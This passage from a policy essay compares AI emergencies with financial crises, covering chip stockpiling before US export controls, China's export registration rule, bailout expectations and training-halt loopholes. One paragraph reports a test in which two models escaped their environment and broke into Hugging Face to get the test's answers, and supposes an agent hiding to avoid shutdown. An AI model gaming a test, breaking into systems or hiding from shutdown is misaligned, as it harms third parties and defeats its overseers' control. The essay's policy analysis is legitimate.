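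One emergency can contain all three kinds of hazard. In July 2026 the Bank of England noted that much of the AI supply chain is in East Asia, and that a few specialised companies dominate many stages of production. Suppose an earthquake there stops production of advanced chips. The earthquake is a passive hazard. Customers who expect rationing order more chips than they need, and investors sell the shares of companies that were counting on new data centres. Both groups are strategic hazards. While officials are busy with them, an adversary, the third kind of hazard, disables a payment system.

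Spare factories and stocks of chips help against the earthquake, and the government can publish its plans for them. To discourage hoarding, it can ration chips according to what each customer bought before the earthquake, so that customers get no more by placing larger orders. The payment system needs a backup that works whether or not the attack is profitable. These responses can also conflict, since describing the backup in detail could reassure depositors but also help the attacker.

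An attacker may choose the timing of such an attack deliberately. Danielsson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, that a cyberattack banks could handle on a calm day can become a crisis when markets are already under stress. On a bad day, people take a missing payment as a sign that the bank is insolvent. An attacker can tell when stress is high from public data, such as banks' borrowing costs, and a patient state can wait for it. It could also create the stress by selling into a thin market or spreading a false report that a bank is failing.

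The evidence that attackers time their attacks is stronger than the evidence that they wait for a financial crisis. In February 2016, hackers whom American prosecutors later linked to North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in an attack that began just before the country's weekend. The hackers also wanted money, so even a hostile state can behave partly like a strategic hazard.

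Some AI incidents are harder to classify. Danielsson describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which two models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain the test's answers. Nothing in this account suggests that the models were trying to harm the company or acting on a prediction of what policymakers would do. An authority can treat such an event much like an industrial accident and concentrate on containment. If an agent began to hide because it expected someone to switch it off, containment designed for accidents would no longer be enough.

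### Stockpiling before American chip controls

The best-documented cases of acting ahead of AI policy involve high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that supply data quickly to an AI processor. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of advanced versions to all of China for the first time, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

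Chinese companies anticipated the American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* relayed press reports that they had begun buying early that year. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* summarised a report that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI processors, learned of the American plan in August and made most of its purchases before the controls arrived.

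The buying was heaviest just before the controls began. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China stockpiled 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and their start. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values that month's purchases at more than $1 billion.

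The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, at roughly eight stacks each. The last month's purchases alone would have equipped about 875,000. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output of all Ascend processors at 805,000, so a month's notice gave Chinese companies about a year's supply.

Demand for this memory was rising everywhere, so some of the buying would have happened anyway. But ordinary growth hardly explains why more than half of the stockpile arrived in one month. The quantities are less certain than the pattern, because they seem to come from one firm's estimates. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and expected China's leading memory maker to produce only 2 million stacks in 2026. If those forecasts are right, the notice period delayed the effect of the controls but didn't prevent it.

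Huawei also obtained about 2 million processors through a shell company. This evaded controls already in force, so a shorter notice period would not have prevented it.

The American government gave less notice in 2026. On 12 November, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that a spying scandal had made Chinese companies fear new limits on their remote use of advanced chips. Four days later, Washington issued a rule that *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) describes as aimed at Chinese use of overseas data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Rushing to rent chips is also less useful than rushing to buy them, because a government can order a data centre to cut off a customer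 but can't easily recover memory chips from a warehouse in Shenzhen.

### China's registration rule and America's order without notice

China tried to deal with the notice period. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but the commerce ministry's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register from the first day until the final list takes effect. The requirement covers exports already under way, and exporters must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

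A company that registers can still export before the final list takes effect, but the ministry will know that it did and where the technology went. Two large developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered within six days, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests the system worked quickly, but it doesn't show whether registration discouraged a rush to export.

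A rush could also have come earlier. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports of July talks about export controls between the ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to reporters, the ministry confirmed that it had consulted major companies beforehand. Those companies may have had three months to move technology abroad without registering it. Comparing their transfers between July and October with those of companies outside the talks would show whether they used the time, but no such figures are public.

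The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies an incentive to publish early. This incentive is weak for most models because MOFCOM promises near-automatic licences for open-source releases. The incentive is stronger for technologies that the ministry plans to ban outright, such as AI that writes and alters malicious code, and nobody can withdraw such a tool once it is public.

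An order with immediate effect leaves no time for any of this. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the American government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it had to disable both models for all customers in order to comply. AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order to reporters. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same software flaws.

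The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with extra safeguards. American customers had lost access for 19 days because of a measure aimed at foreigners. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that other countries now have a strong incentive to develop their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. If they do, they will be acting in anticipation of another order. Counting the foreign customers who switched in June and stayed away in July would show how large this effect is.

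### Do lenders expect governments to rescue AI companies?

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, the finance chief of OpenAI, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a government backstop or guarantee could help finance the company's chips. OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its yearly revenue was approaching $20 billion. Friar soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

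The episode shows that one borrower had thought about public support. It doesn't show whether lenders count on that support, which matters more now that they have lent so much more. AI-related companies had issued about $450 billion of debt by early September 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’*. The Bank of England expected the hyperscalers, the large technology companies that build most of the data centres, to issue over $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

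Cheap loans to these companies are not evidence of moral hazard, because most of the companies have little debt and would look safe even without a rescue. Weaker borrowers, such as independent data-centre operators, would provide a better test. If their lenders had been counting on Washington, the interest rates they charged should have jumped when Sacks ruled out a bailout. Oracle was borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, and in December 2025 the cost of insuring its debt reached its highest level since 2009. This is one sign that Oracle's lenders were not counting on a rescue, since they evidently thought they could lose money.

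Sacks's argument is convincing if one developer fails alone, but weaker if they all fail together, which is when the earlier theory of collective risk-taking predicts a rescue. A chip company may invest in a developer that spends the money on that company's chips, so trouble at either hurts the other. In November 2026 the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress was becoming more likely to spread.

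The Bank's staff had estimated the damage in July. In their scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2%, with about half of the effect coming through more expensive credit and 36% through share prices. British banks had already passed tests against shocks at least as severe. A government facing this scenario could plausibly let AI companies fail. However, the scenario has government bond markets continuing to work, and the Bank thought the consequences could be worse if they stopped working.

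Some of the selling in such a fall would be predictable. American funds that promise a multiple of each day's change in share prices hold about $200 billion. A fund that doubles the daily change must sell after a fall to keep its borrowing in proportion. If all $200 billion were in funds that double the daily change, a 5% fall would force them to sell $20 billion of shares that day, and other traders could sell first.

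A government that wants to refuse to rescue a company should decide beforehand which services it can't do without. It could promise to keep a hospital's AI system running under a new owner, and state just as clearly that the old owner's shareholders and lenders will bear the losses. In July 2008 Paulson left open whether shareholders and lenders would bear the losses at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

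### A training halt with 14 days' notice

Governments have not yet ordered a general halt to large training runs, so these figures are invented. Suppose a developer's own chips do one unit of computing a day. Its training run needs 100 units and has used 70, and each further unit costs $2 million. The finished model would be worth $400 million more than the unfinished one. The government then announces that all runs above 40 units must stop in 14 days.

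At its normal pace the developer would reach only 84 units, so it has to rent other chips for the remaining 16 to finish in time. If these cost $5 million a unit, it spends $28 million on its own chips and $80 million on rented ones, and gains $292 million compared with stopping at once. Hurrying would still pay at any rent below about $23 million a unit, more than eleven times the normal cost. In practice, adding chips brings diminishing returns and new errors, and rival developers would be bidding for the same chips. But a developer with this much to gain would also be tempted to skip safety tests.

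Splitting the run is even more profitable. The developer stops at 70 units, saves the model, and starts a "new" run from the saved copy. This run uses 30 units, which is below the limit. If splitting costs $60 million for computing and $20 million in lost efficiency, the developer gains $320 million and has no deadline to meet. The rule therefore has to count all the computing that went into a model, including earlier runs. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts later training by the same developer in this way. A developer could still train a small model on a large one's answers, and covering that would need a separate rule.

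The table assumes that the government has closed the splitting loophole.

| Measure | Gain from speeding up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days' notice | $292m | Developers rush |
| Immediate effect | None after the announcement | No time to correct mistakes |
| Registration only | $292m | Officials see the rush but can't stop it |
| Registration, with each run held to its earlier pace | None | Some runs may stay hidden |
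| Several steps, the first after 14 days | $292m | Developers finish before the first step |
| Charge of $20m for each unit above the earlier pace | A loss of $28m | A failing company may be unable to pay |

Making a halt take effect immediately does not rule out a rush before the announcement. A developer 30 days from finishing could finish in 14 by spending an extra $48 million. That is worth doing if the developer thinks the chance of a halt during the other 16 days is above about one in eight, so leaks and public debate could start the rush.

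Several steps work less well here than in a money market fund, because a developer gains the whole $400 million at the end of the training run. A developer that finishes before the first step takes effect still gets the full amount. Steps would help more if half-trained models were nearly as useful as finished ones, or if the first step took effect at once.

Penalties also have to deter developers from continuing in secret after the deadline. Finishing the last 16 units at the normal cost would gain them $368 million. If inspectors catch one offender in five, the fine has to exceed $1.84 billion, which many companies couldn't pay. A ban on selling any model finished in breach of the rule removes most of the gain directly, unless the developer mainly wants the model for its own research.

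Registration with a fixed pace looks like the best choice when officials can tolerate two more weeks of training. They should base the permitted pace on records made before the announcement, since developers would otherwise register a faster one. If officials think the run itself is dangerous, they should stop it immediately and accept any mistakes that result.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

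A central bank can promise unlimited support because it creates its own currency. Governments can't create chips, electricity or security experts on demand. If a government promised emergency computing to every hospital but had enough for only half of them, each hospital would have a reason to claim early, just as traders had a reason to attack the limited bond purchases in the earlier example. The lesson that a larger promise can cost less therefore doesn't apply to most AI emergencies. Software repairs come closest to an exception because copying them costs almost nothing, though each organisation still has to install them. Central banks could still create unlimited money in an AI emergency, but Danielsson points out that an attack on payment systems could keep emergency lending from reaching the banks.

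Making an attack unprofitable works on traders, and to some extent on criminals. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, first estimated that victims paid about $800 million in ransoms in 2024, roughly a third less than the year before. But criminals did not attack less often, so the lower profits had not driven them out. A hostile state may not care about profit at all. Danielsson argues that penalties don't work on AI, since neither jail nor losing a bonus deters it. That claim is too broad, because a tax or fee changes what an agent that trades for profit earns. The claim does fit the models that broke into Hugging Face, though, since their goal was to get a set of answers.

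In 1992 the Bank of England could see the pressure on the pound from minute to minute. Chip rental prices could similarly warn of a rush to finish training AI models. But prices don't reveal an intruder waiting inside a bank's network, or a training run that a developer has hidden. Officials who have handled many attacks on calm days may also be overconfident about handling the same attack in a crisis. The advice to watch for signs of a failing defence is therefore of little use without inspections and a duty to report incidents.

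The last difference is that some AI harms cannot be undone. Britain's economy recovered after the failed defence of the pound, so a limit on losses was a sensible way to decide when to stop. But thieves who copy the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) can keep them for good, so an authority has to act earlier and on weaker evidence. If a halt costs $2 billion and would prevent an accident costing $100 billion, it is worth ordering when the chance of the accident is above 2%. At a 2% chance, about 49 halts in 50 would turn out to be unnecessary, and each would give developers practice in preparing for the next.

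### Incentives for firms, insurers and users

Even when attackers ignore costs, other people's decisions also affect how much damage an attack does. Suppose a company can install a software repair today for $1 million or wait a month. There is a 5% chance of an attack in the meantime, and the attackers' motives affect the company's choice only by changing that chance. An attack would cost the company $10 million and its customers $40 million. Installing the repair today would save the company $0.5 million on average, which is less than the repair costs, so it waits. If it had to compensate its customers, the average saving would be $2.5 million, and it would install the repair.

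Insurers can have the same effect. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many raised premiums and refused to cover companies that protected their systems with passwords alone. Users can also help by keeping tested backups, which give them less reason to pay a ransom.

Insurers have also begun to treat criminals and adversaries differently. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. A victim may not know for months whether a state was responsible, and therefore whether its policy will pay. Governments will probably face demands to cover these losses. If they agree, they could make prompt repairs and tested backups a condition of cover, much as pension schemes must sign up in advance to borrow from the Bank of England in a crisis.
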